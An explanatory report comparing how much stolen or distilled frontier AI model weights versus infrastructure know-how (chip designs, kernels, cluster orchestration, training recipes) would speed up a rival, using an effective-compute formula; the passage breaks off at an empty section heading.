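# Which AI infrastructure know-how helps a rival most, compared with model weights

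## What a frontier AI developer has that a rival could take

Frontier AI models are the most capable artificial intelligence systems of their day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, produce them by training neural networks. During training, software passes trillions of words of text and code through a network and, at each step, slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. When training ends, these numbers, called the model weights, are the model. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run it.

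Before a developer has model weights, somebody has to design and make the chips, write the software that drives them, and keep tens of thousands of them working on one task for weeks or months. Infrastructure know-how is the knowledge of how to design, program, connect and operate these chips. It is useful to a rival, meaning any company or state trying to catch up with the leading AI developers or overtake them. Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or run advanced AI from the first developers to others, whether or not the first developers want this.

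### The chip and the factory

A training run starts with accelerators, chips for AI calculations. Nvidia sells the best-known kind, the GPU (graphics processing unit). Google designs its own, the TPU (tensor processing unit). In April 2026, Google announced the TPU 8t for training. It works in groups of 9,600, and one group can perform 121 billion billion low-precision calculations a second, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs* by Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure.

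Designing such a chip takes years, and most of the output is files. The industry analysts Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) describe the steps in *The EDA Primer*. Engineers first write code that states what each part of the chip does on every tick of its clock. Other engineers test that code, which can take up to 70% of the project's effort. Design software then converts the code into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and wires them together, and the team sends the finished layout to a factory as a file of several gigabytes. That file is an example of codified knowledge, which is knowledge that people can write down and copy. The full definition of one chip, with all its tests, fills several petabytes, roughly a million times as much as the layout file. Only about 20 to 30% of the code in most modern chips of this complexity is custom, and the team reuses the rest from older designs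 or licenses it from suppliers.

Several companies handle these designs. Google has worked with the chip firm Broadcom on TPUs since 2015 and has now added MediaTek, while the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. Within the company, Google limited access to its TPU secrets to employees whose duties related to them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of a former Google engineer.

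A chip factory consists of equipment and people. Each batch of chips takes three to four months and thousands of processing steps to make. TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in its Arizona site, which would hold six such factories along with packaging and research facilities, according to *Epilogue* (2026), the last part of a Stanford case study on the state's chip industry. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* estimates that one leading-edge factory employs between 1,100 and 1,350 engineers and about 950 to 1,200 technicians.

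Much of what those people know is tacit knowledge, which comes from skill and experience and is hard to convey in documents. TSMC's engineers are the standard example. *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High Skilled Foreign Talent*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes on-the-job training and mentorship as the best ways to pass on what they know. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) reports that, in a 2023 US government survey, chip companies said even qualified engineers who are new to the industry typically need one to two more years of training. An AI developer that has TSMC make its chips holds little of this knowledge, so a thief inside the developer would find little of it to take.

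### The software that drives the chips

Researchers describe a model in a general programming framework such as PyTorch or JAX. A compiler, such as Google's XLA, then turns that program into instructions for a particular chip. When researchers want more speed than the compiler gives them, engineers write kernels, which are small, heavily tuned programs that each perform one operation on an accelerator. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, by Gupta and Mugazambi of Google (2026), describes Pallas, Google's special language for writing kernels. Good kernels raise utilisation, the share of a chip's peak calculating speed that a training run achieves while running.

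*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually open account of this work. It describes how a Swiss public supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips over about three months, using more than 6 million chip-hours. The researchers had chosen an uncommon mathematical function for the network, and it failed to compile with certain versions of the software. The centre's engineers traced the fault into the lower layers of the software and wrote their own kernel, which they then made about 20% faster.

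The kernel is a small file that anybody could copy, but finding the fault took specialists. Some of the best code in this layer is public anyway. Nvidia relied on open-source kernels to train its Nemotron 3 Ultra model in a very compact 4-bit number format, according to the company's account, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

### The network and the cluster

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so engineers split it across many chips, which train it in step. The chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data, and some links between them are much faster than others. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes that chips inside one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, while separate machines exchange only tens. If the engineers divide the work badly, chips sit idle waiting for one another. Google's network can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, and Gupta and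 Mugazambi write that its Pathways software can spread one training cluster over more than a million chips.

Cluster orchestration is the software that assigns work to thousands of chips and recovers when some of them fail. US prosecutors described Google's version as the "brain" of its data centres. Recovery matters because failures are frequent at this size. If each network link breaks once every five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will have a break about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate of under half an hour between failures for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Meta's training run for Llama 3 in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

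A single fault can stop the whole job, so engineers regularly save a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one. The Apertus team saved every 250 steps. Engineers measure how well this works by goodput, the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress that it keeps. Google is aiming for more than 97% with the TPU 8t. On a 90-day run, each percentage point is nearly a day of training. Goodput is different from utilisation, which is how close the chips come to their peak speed. A run can go for a month without a break, and so have excellent goodput, while its chips reach only a fraction of that speed.

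The switches and cables here are equipment, the orchestration software is code, and the rest is the judgement of the people on duty. Coles and colleagues list nine layers, from the model's program down to the network and the storage system, and they traced some of their unstable runs to mismatched versions of neighbouring layers. They are now building tools that give less experienced users a rough version of an expert's diagnosis, which codifies a little of the staff's tacit knowledge.

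People who work on data-centre software need broad access to company information. The former Google engineer's job on that software gave him authorised access to confidential material on the hardware, the software and the AI models that ran on them. Prosecutors charged him with taking trade secrets from among more than 1,000 confidential files.

### The training recipe

Once the machines are ready, the developer needs a training recipe: the model's design, the mix and order of the data, and the settings that govern how the model learns. Nvidia published much of its recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights. It trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, prioritizing variety in the first 15 trillion and quality in the last 5 trillion. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, rose over the first 200 billion tokens, stayed level,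 and fell over the last 5 trillion. Nvidia then used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, with more than ten specialist models as teachers.

Those settings would fit on a page or two, while the data is far bulkier. The prepared text for Apertus took up 63 terabytes. But the published account also describes how the model's errors began to climb around 16 trillion tokens, a problem the settings didn't help with. Nvidia's engineers never found the cause. They went back to the checkpoint at 15 trillion, started lowering the learning rate immediately, and decided to end the run at 20 trillion.

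Parts of a recipe count as algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. An insight that makes them cheaper raises effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software and algorithms use it. If a developer with 10,000 chips halves the calculation it needs for a given result, its effective compute matches that of a developer with 20,000 chips and the old method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research institute RAND, describes such insights as scattered across code, documents and people's heads. The smallest take a few sentences to explain, while the largest take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. The company must share many of them widely among its staff before it can use them. Their shelf life, which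 is how long a secret stays valuable before something better supersedes it or somebody else finds it independently, can be weeks or years.

How much an outsider can do with a recipe depends on its absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge given its staff, equipment and experience. SmolLM3 is a small model with 3 billion weights, and its makers released the whole recipe, but training it took 384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A university group without such a cluster can read the whole recipe and still be unable to repeat the run, a gap that *Puro-2B* (2026) describes.

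### The weights

Weights, the last item in the chain, are a long list of numbers, and the file size is the count of numbers multiplied by the space each one takes. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the 550 billion weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra fill 1.1 terabytes, and a compressed 4-bit version needs a little over a quarter of that. V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights, which would take 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has 2.8 trillion, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). At 16 bits, those would take 5.6 terabytes, which would still fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

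Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Google's TPU 8i, a chip for serving finished models, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four can hold the 16-bit weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra. A real service would need more chips for working memory and speed, but far fewer than the thousands used in a large training run. Because the weights are a single digital object, a company can keep them on a few guarded servers, and most of its staff can use the model without access to the weights themselves.

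### How the knowledge spreads

Most of the ways a rival can get these things are legal. The most obvious is reading what companies publish. Google's engineers described the TPU 8t's structure and network on the company's blog, and Nvidia published its training settings.

Open-source releases go further by providing the working software, recipes or models themselves. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that Nvidia has released training software that it ran on 12,288 of its own GPUs for a model with 2 trillion weights. *ATTUNE* (2026) presents a system that tunes training runs automatically, with a public leaderboard of more than 60 tuned recipes that other teams can adopt. An open-weight release provides the finished model, and an open-recipe release adds the training code, the settings, and the data or a way to reconstruct it. DeepSeek offers the V4 weights and code under the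 permissive MIT licence, while Nvidia released the weights, recipe and data for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Hiring is the main way a rival gains tacit knowledge. Pan reported in *US-China tech war* (*South China Morning Post*) that engineers who trained at TSMC and other Taiwanese plants have been a major source of know-how for China's chip industry. Employees who change jobs must leave their old employer's documents behind. Google's contract, for example, requires staff to hold confidential information "in strict confidence".

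A rival can often buy the use of a technology without learning how to make it. For example, it can rent TPUs from Google's cloud service and learn little about their internal design. It can also license ready-made parts of a chip, such as processor cores from ARM.

Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions by examining it. The law often allows this for an honestly bought product, although patents and contracts set limits. A rival examining an AI model may only be able to study its answers and their timing, which can reveal part of its design. A rival can also distill a model from the outside by training its own model on the answers, though the terms of service may forbid this.

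Theft is the illegal route, whether by an employee who copies files for a new venture or an intruder who breaks into the network. Both the weights and the know-how can be stolen.

A rival could in principle obtain any link of the chain by one of these routes, whether a chip layout, a manufacturing engineer, a set of kernels, an orchestration system, a recipe or a finished model. Weights would give it a working model at once, whereas know-how would mainly help it build later ones. The item that would most shorten its path to frontier models also depends on what it already has. A state with its own chip plants and a start-up with rented GPUs lack different things, so a file that saves one of them a year of work may be of no use to the other.

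## How to compare the gain from weights with the gain from know-how

Weights and know-how can be compared by how many months sooner each would let a rival reach a given level of AI. The gain from weights depends mostly on how long the model stays ahead of others. Estimating the gain from know-how takes some arithmetic.

### What a copy of the weights allows

A rival that has a frontier model's weights and enough chips can run the model the same day for its own staff, customers or army. It can also distill the model as much as it likes, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples to make it better at one job. A company that distills someone else's model over the internet has to pay for the answers and may lose its account. It often can't see the model's step-by-step reasoning either, because many US developers hide it to prevent copying, according to *Adversarial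 Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. A rival with the weights can see the reasoning and doesn't need to buy answers or keep an account.

Getting a model immediately matters most when its owner doesn't sell it. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission on China that China had limited motives for stealing AI until recently, but that cybersecurity was changing this. Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Lohn added that the AI companies also hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which would tempt a thief even if the weights didn't.

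A new owner learns much less from the weights about building the next model. The file's layout reveals the network's size and structure, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. But the file does not contain the training data, the kernels, the settings that failed or the reasons for choosing the ones that worked. For example, nobody could tell from the finished weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra that its engineers had gone back to an earlier checkpoint.

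A stolen copy of a model also falls behind as newer models come out. The research group Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026 for anyone to download, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, so the two are about level. Someone who stole GPT-5 on its first day would have had, eight months later, roughly what everyone else could get for free. By then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.5, which scores 158.

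A thief who took a model before its release would have longer to use it, since everybody else would have to wait for the release. Fine-tuning can also keep a copy useful for a while, but a rival that can't train a successor falls further behind with every new frontier model.

### When the model does the research

In 2026 AI models do a large share of the research inside the leading companies, so a rival that gets a copy of the weights also gains research labour. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* raises the possibility that stolen internal models could speed up China's AI research enough for it to catch up with the US in the long run.

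Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, estimated how much AI has raised researchers' output at Anthropic. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI has not sped up the other half. In a standard economic model of how two kinds of work combine, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Other versions of the model mostly gave between 2.3 and 2.9, and Kwa settled on 2.5. If AI writes much wordier code than people do, the true figure could be nearer 2.

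Research also needs chips for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up in research equals the speed-up in labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the increase in computing power to the power of 0.45. With the same chips, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace, which is consistent with this result. The estimate is Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

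OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent labour for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's staff also report that the agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. So a strong model can stand in for some infrastructure know-how, although OpenAI's agents work with OpenAI's own code, which a stolen copy wouldn't have.

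A rival would gain less than the full 1.8 times speedup because its researchers already have their own models. By Kwa's figures, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 8 times two quarters later. The same formulas convert those to research speeds of about 1.3 and 1.8. A rival whose models were half a year behind would do research about 1.4 times as fast with the stolen model as with its own. Its own models would catch up with the stolen one after six months, by which time it would have gained a little over two months of research. This rough estimate assumes that better models caused the whole rise in output, but some of it surely came from people learning to use them.

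The agents also need chips. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of model time a day at commercial prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. A rival short of chips would have to choose between running agents and running experiments.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gives a rival part of what the weights would, without having to steal them. In a small-scale case in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 further. The case is reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

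A strong model can do more for a weaker one than supply answers. CNAS describes developers using it to invent practice problems, clean training data and grade the weaker model's attempts. Grading matters more as the tasks get harder. Almost any program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large codebase has been translated into another programming language without losing features.

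Anthropic says three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to refine its R1 model.

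On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematically distilling US AI models (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). The agencies wrote that distillation was "the critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. They said Moonshot had distilled 18 US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3. They accepted that AI developers commonly distill models for legitimate reasons, but objected to the scale and targeting in this case.

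China rejected the charge. Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington called it a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and that Mao Ning of the foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance and strength in science. The two governments had already discussed the issue privately in Chengdu in July, when Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

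Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, US companies are already losing much of the value of their weights through their own paid services. If the other two are right, the Chinese companies' own engineering has contributed a good deal, and better know-how would increase that contribution.

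Nobody outside the companies can yet measure how much distillation helps Chinese developers. CNAS explains that a clean test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data. Test scores don't help much either. Chinese models come closest to US ones in subjects such as coding and science, which may be easier to distill, but their developers may have put more work into those subjects because they are profitable. CNAS still concludes that distillation works, since well-run companies in a fierce market would be unlikely to spend so much on it otherwise. That is a reasonable argument for some benefit, but it is little help in estimating how much.

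Distillation has one advantage over stolen weights: the rival can switch to newer frontier models as they are released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But a distilled model reproduces only some of the original's abilities, and the rival needs a decent model of its own to start from and the chips to train it.

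### The gap between open and closed models

The best measure of how quickly a stolen copy loses its advantage is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier was not clearly ahead of it. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher than the older closed model. A similar study in October 2025 found an average lag of three months.

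More recent figures are larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In a September test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind. These tests are narrower than the index, so they don't show that the overall gap has widened. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind, according to Lawfare.

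Epoch gives two reasons why its index may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. But users don't need the best model for every job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue.

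Chinese models have stayed a few months behind US models since early 2025. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that a cycle of distilling and then releasing explains this steady lag better than independent work does. But the lag would also be steady if both sides' resources grew at the same yearly rate, or if Chinese developers learned from published papers a few months after US companies put the same ideas to use.

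The size of the training runs is more informative. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 6 trillion trillion calculations to train, and that GPT-5 took about 66 trillion trillion, eleven times as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and GPT-5 scores 150. If algorithms get three times as efficient every year, the half-year between the two releases explains a factor of about 1.7, which leaves a factor of six or seven unexplained. Some of that could come from distillation, good engineering, tuning to public tests, or an error in the GPT-5 figure, which Epoch labels speculative.

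### A yardstick for know-how

Know-how comes without a finished model, so its benefit has to appear in what the rival's own chips achieve. Effective compute measures this, and it is the product of five factors:

**Effective compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × goodput × algorithmic efficiency**

Suppose a rival has 20,000 chips, runs them at 25% of peak speed while training, and makes useful progress 70% of the time. The cluster then does the work of 3,500 perfect chips (20,000 × 0.25 × 0.70). If those figures rose to 45% and 90%, it would do the work of 8,100. If the rival also learned a training method that needed a third as much computation, the cluster would match 24,300 perfect chips using the old method.

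Each kind of know-how acts mainly on one or two of the factors.

| Factor | Know-how that raises it | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chip manufacturing | Factory output, money and export rules |
| Peak speed | Accelerator design, chip manufacturing | What factories can make |
| Utilisation | Compilers, kernels and communication libraries | 100% |
| Goodput | Cluster orchestration and recovery from failures | 100% |
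| Algorithmic efficiency | Training recipes and other algorithmic insights | None known |

To turn a gain into time, compare it with how fast the rival was improving anyway. Call the gain *m*, so that 1.8 means 1.8 times the effective compute. Call the rival's normal yearly growth in effective compute *G*. After *t* months without the stolen know-how, its effective compute would have grown by G to the power of t/12. Setting that equal to m and solving for t gives the number of months that the know-how saves:

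**Months saved = 12 × ln(m) / ln(G)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, gains that multiply together save months that add up.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that computing power for frontier training grows about fivefold a year and that better algorithms add a gain of about threefold a year. The algorithm estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023. Multiplying the two gives a G of 15. G is 3 for a rival that cannot get any more chips, because only its algorithms improve. Kwa uses a lower figure for the growth in computing power, threefold a year, which would make G about 9. The gains in the next table are illustrative and don't come from any recorded theft.

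| Illustrative gain | m | Months saved, G = 15 | Months saved, G = 9 | Months saved, G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation from 25% to 45% | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Goodput from 70% to 90% | 1.29 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| One year of algorithmic progress | 3 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| All three | 6.9 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 21.2 |

Utilisation and goodput can't exceed 100%, so secrets about them can help a rival only so much. Raising utilisation from 25% to 100%, which no real training run achieves, would save a fast-growing rival about six months. Raising goodput from 70% to 100% would save it less than two months. A rival that already runs at 45% utilisation and 90% goodput would gain nothing from the secrets in the first two rows. Better algorithms have no such limit, and a rival can benefit from new ones every year.

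Know-how also saves more time for a rival that is short of chips. If a rival's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it would reach 1.8 times its present level in 2.6 months without the know-how, mostly by adding chips. With a fixed stock of chips, it would need more than six months of better algorithms to get there. This is a reason to expect companies under export controls to want such secrets most.

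The leader's growth rate determines how much of its lead a gain closes, which is different from the time the rival saves on its own path. If the leader grows 15-fold a year, a 1.8-fold gain closes 2.6 months of its lead, whatever the rival's situation. If the rival's chips stay fixed while the leader's computing power grows fivefold a year, the leader's new chips cancel out that gain in four to five months.

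Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a trick narrows the gap only if it helps companies with little computing power more than those with a lot, since a tenfold difference stays tenfold when both sides use the same trick. A published method often doesn't narrow the gap, but a stolen one usually does, because the leader was already using it and gains nothing new.

### Where the formula can mislead

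The factors affect one another, although the formula treats them as independent. A new training method often uses operations that nobody has written fast kernels for yet, as happened to the Apertus team with its uncommon function. Suppose a stolen recipe makes a rival's algorithms three times as efficient but drops its utilisation from 45% to 30% until its engineers catch up. The real gain is then twofold, and with 15-fold growth it saves about three months instead of 4.9. Chips are a bigger obstacle, because know-how for one kind may do little for a rival that has another. DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, according to Lawfare.

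The formula also leaves out people. A company uses much of its computing power for experiments rather than the final training run, and experiments also depend on the staff's ideas. By the formula Kwa borrowed, 1.8 times the computing power makes research about 1.3 times as fast. The months in the table therefore fit a single large training run better than a company's whole research programme.

The value of a stolen gain also depends on its shelf life, or how long the advantage lasts. The table is calculated as if the rival would otherwise have had to earn the gain at its usual pace. But if Nvidia publishes equally good kernels three months later, the rival's advantage lasts three months, and afterwards it is ahead only by whatever it did in that time. Shelf lives run from weeks to years, so the same m can be worth very different amounts. Even a short advantage can matter if it falls during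 a big training run, because the finished model keeps the benefit.

The last weakness is probably the largest. The formula starts from the gain a rival achieves, which may be only part of the gain the secret gave its original owner. Somebody has to adapt the code to different machines, and the people who knew why it worked are still at the original company. If the rival achieves only the square root of the full multiplier m, which is half the gain on the formula's logarithmic scale, it saves half as many months. A year of algorithmic progress might then save a fast-growing rival 2.4 months instead of 4.9, before counting the time its engineers spend adapting it. A rival with little absorptive capacity could gain almost nothing.

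### One model, or the ability to build more

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, someone who steals model weights can use the capability immediately, with no further research. Someone who steals an algorithmic insight gains what they call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to one model after another and adapt it to their own machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model, but they did not try to measure the effect of stealing any particular insight.

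One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Stealing the core technique before its inventors published it would not have given a thief a model to use. But the thief could have made every large language model it trained afterwards much more useful, and the benefit would have accumulated from one generation to the next.

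If a rival that is six months behind and improving as fast as the leader took the leader's weights, it would draw level on the first day, a bigger gain than any single secret in the table would give it. Six months later, its own new models would be as good as the copy, and its remaining gain would be whatever it had earned in the meantime plus perhaps two months of faster research. If it instead took the kernels and the orchestration software and made full use of them, it would see no benefit at first. After its next training run, it would be 3.7 months further along than otherwise, and its later models would keep the benefit until other companies caught up or its own engineers would have found the same improvements anyway.

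On these assumptions, weights are better for a rival that needs a strong model now, such as a state that wants one for cyber operations, while know-how is better for a rival that expects to train many models and can use what it steals. The assumption most likely to fail is that a stolen model adds only about two months of research. If models eventually do most of the work of inventing training methods and writing kernels, a copy of the weights will also produce the insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat as separate from the weights, at a speed limited by the rival's chips.

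Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a group without the capacity to carry out a stolen recipe might still sell it to someone better equipped, or use it to fix one weakness.

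## Accelerator designs

A better accelerator design raises the peak speed of each chip, which is one term in the formula for effective compute. A rival can look for a better design in stolen files, in a finished chip or in what chip companies publish. Engineers record a design at several levels, from a description of what the chip does to a drawing of every wire, and the rival's gain depends on which of these it finds.

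### The levels of a design

The most general level is the architecture, which sets out the chip's processing units, its memory and the paths between them. It includes the instruction set, the list of commands the chip can carry out. Google's TPU has four main components, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The TensorCore does most of the calculating. The SparseCore, also known as BarnaCore, handles sparse computation, in which a chip fetches scattered entries from very large tables. A memory interface connects the chip to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. The inter-chip interconnect links thousands of TPUs.

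Former Google engineer Linwei Ding copied the instruction sets, protocols, internal specifications and implementation details for all four. Tom's Hardware's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing GPU and TPU trade secrets* reports that a jury has since convicted him on 14 counts.

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the same components in the generation Google deployed in 2020. Each chip has two TensorCores, each with four grids of 128 by 128 multipliers. Four SparseCores take up about 5% of the chip's area and make recommendation models, which choose things like advertisements, run five to seven times as fast. The memory interface delivers 1,200 gigabytes a second, and six links to other chips carry 50 gigabytes a second each. A rival with Google's internal documents on such a chip could skip a lot of trial and error, but its own engineers would still have to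 design the circuits.

The next level down is the logic description, which engineers write as code. This is probably the most useful level for a rival with its own chip engineers, since its engineers can change the code and use design software to produce a layout for whichever factory they use. They would also want Google's tests, because without them it is hard to tell whether a changed design still works.

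The physical layout records the shape and position of every transistor and wire, layer by layer. A rival with access to the right factory could have the chip made from the layout. Improving the chip would be much harder, because the layout doesn't include an explanation of what each circuit is for.

The last level is the package and the board. Factories can't print a single piece of silicon, or die, much larger than 850 square millimetres, so chipmakers put several dies in one package, next to the memory, on a base with thousands of fine wires. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large dies and eight stacks of HBM. Google's TPU v4 has one die and four stacks, and four of these packages share a liquid-cooled board. A rival could use some of this knowledge with different chips. For example, Google connects its racks through switches that steer light with tiny mirrors, which lets engineers route around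 broken machines and start using each rack as soon as it is ready. The older TPU v3 systems were unusable until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the switches and their optical parts account for under 5% of the system's cost.

### A layout fits one factory

A chip factory gives its customers a kit for each manufacturing process, with rules on how narrow and how close together the wires can be, a library of ready-drawn logic gates, and data on how fast the transistors switch. Design software uses the kit to build the layout. Another factory's gates have different sizes and speeds, so signals in a layout moved there would arrive too early or too late, and its machines might not be able to print some of the shapes. Engineers therefore go back to the logic description and place and wire the whole chip again. The memory interface and the chip-to-chip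 links are harder to move because their circuits depend on fine electrical behaviour, and specialists usually have to redesign them.

Tesla owns the design of its AI5 chip and has help from two factories, yet it produced a separate layout for each. Elon Musk wrote that TSMC and Samsung will make slightly different versions "simply because they translate designs to physical form differently" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made*). Tesla sent Samsung its finished layout months after TSMC had received one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*. A thief with only the TSMC layout would lack both the logic description and the factories' help.

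Moving to an older process also makes the chip bigger. Epoch AI puts the density of TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips, at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has a density of 113 million. A 500-square-millimetre die would grow to nearly 1,000 square millimetres at SMIC, more than its machines can print in one piece. Engineers would have to split the design into two halves and rework how data moves between them.

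### Taking a finished chip apart

A rival without the design files can try to recover the design from the chip itself. Reverse engineers open the package, strip the die one layer at a time, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software stitches thousands of images together, identifies the transistors and wires, and produces a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The process destroys the chip, and a perfect result requires several copies of the chip.

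Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 academic papers on the subject and found that research lags far behind chip manufacturing. Most papers that stated the age of their chips dealt with processes from 1999 to 2010. Only four covered the transistor type that chipmakers adopted around 2012, and none covered the newest type, which arrived around 2022. The best image-recognition software still makes mistakes, and Karadağ and colleagues consider manual correction unavoidable. If the software misread one in a million of TPU v4's 22 billion transistors, engineers would have 22,000 errors to find.

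Secret work may be well ahead of published research. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and its main users are government agencies, defence contractors and specialist firms, which have little reason to publish. But even a perfect netlist has no names or comments. Researchers call it a "sea of gates", and somebody still has to work out which gates form a multiplier and why the designers put it there.

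Time is the larger problem, because a finished chip reflects decisions made several years earlier. Google deployed TPU v3 in 2018 and TPU v4 two years later, with twice as many matrix multipliers and a new 128-megabyte shared memory that made the chip about 1.2 times as fast. A rival could not have learned about that memory from a perfect copy of v3. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that the TPU 8i, Google's 2026 chip for serving models, has a new unit for combining results from many cores in place of its predecessor's four SparseCores. A new network also cuts the longest route between 1,024 chips from 16 steps to seven. A rival that had spent those years copying an older TPU would have built a serving chip around parts that Google no longer wanted in its own, although Google kept the SparseCore in its training chip, the TPU 8t.

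Quicker ways of examining a chip reveal less but cost very little. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, ran small timing programs on a working Ascend 950PR, an accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei. By measuring how long each core took to read from memory, they sorted the cores into two groups that matched the chip's two dies and worked out which cores share resources. These findings are useful for writing kernels but not enough to build a chip.

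### What is already public

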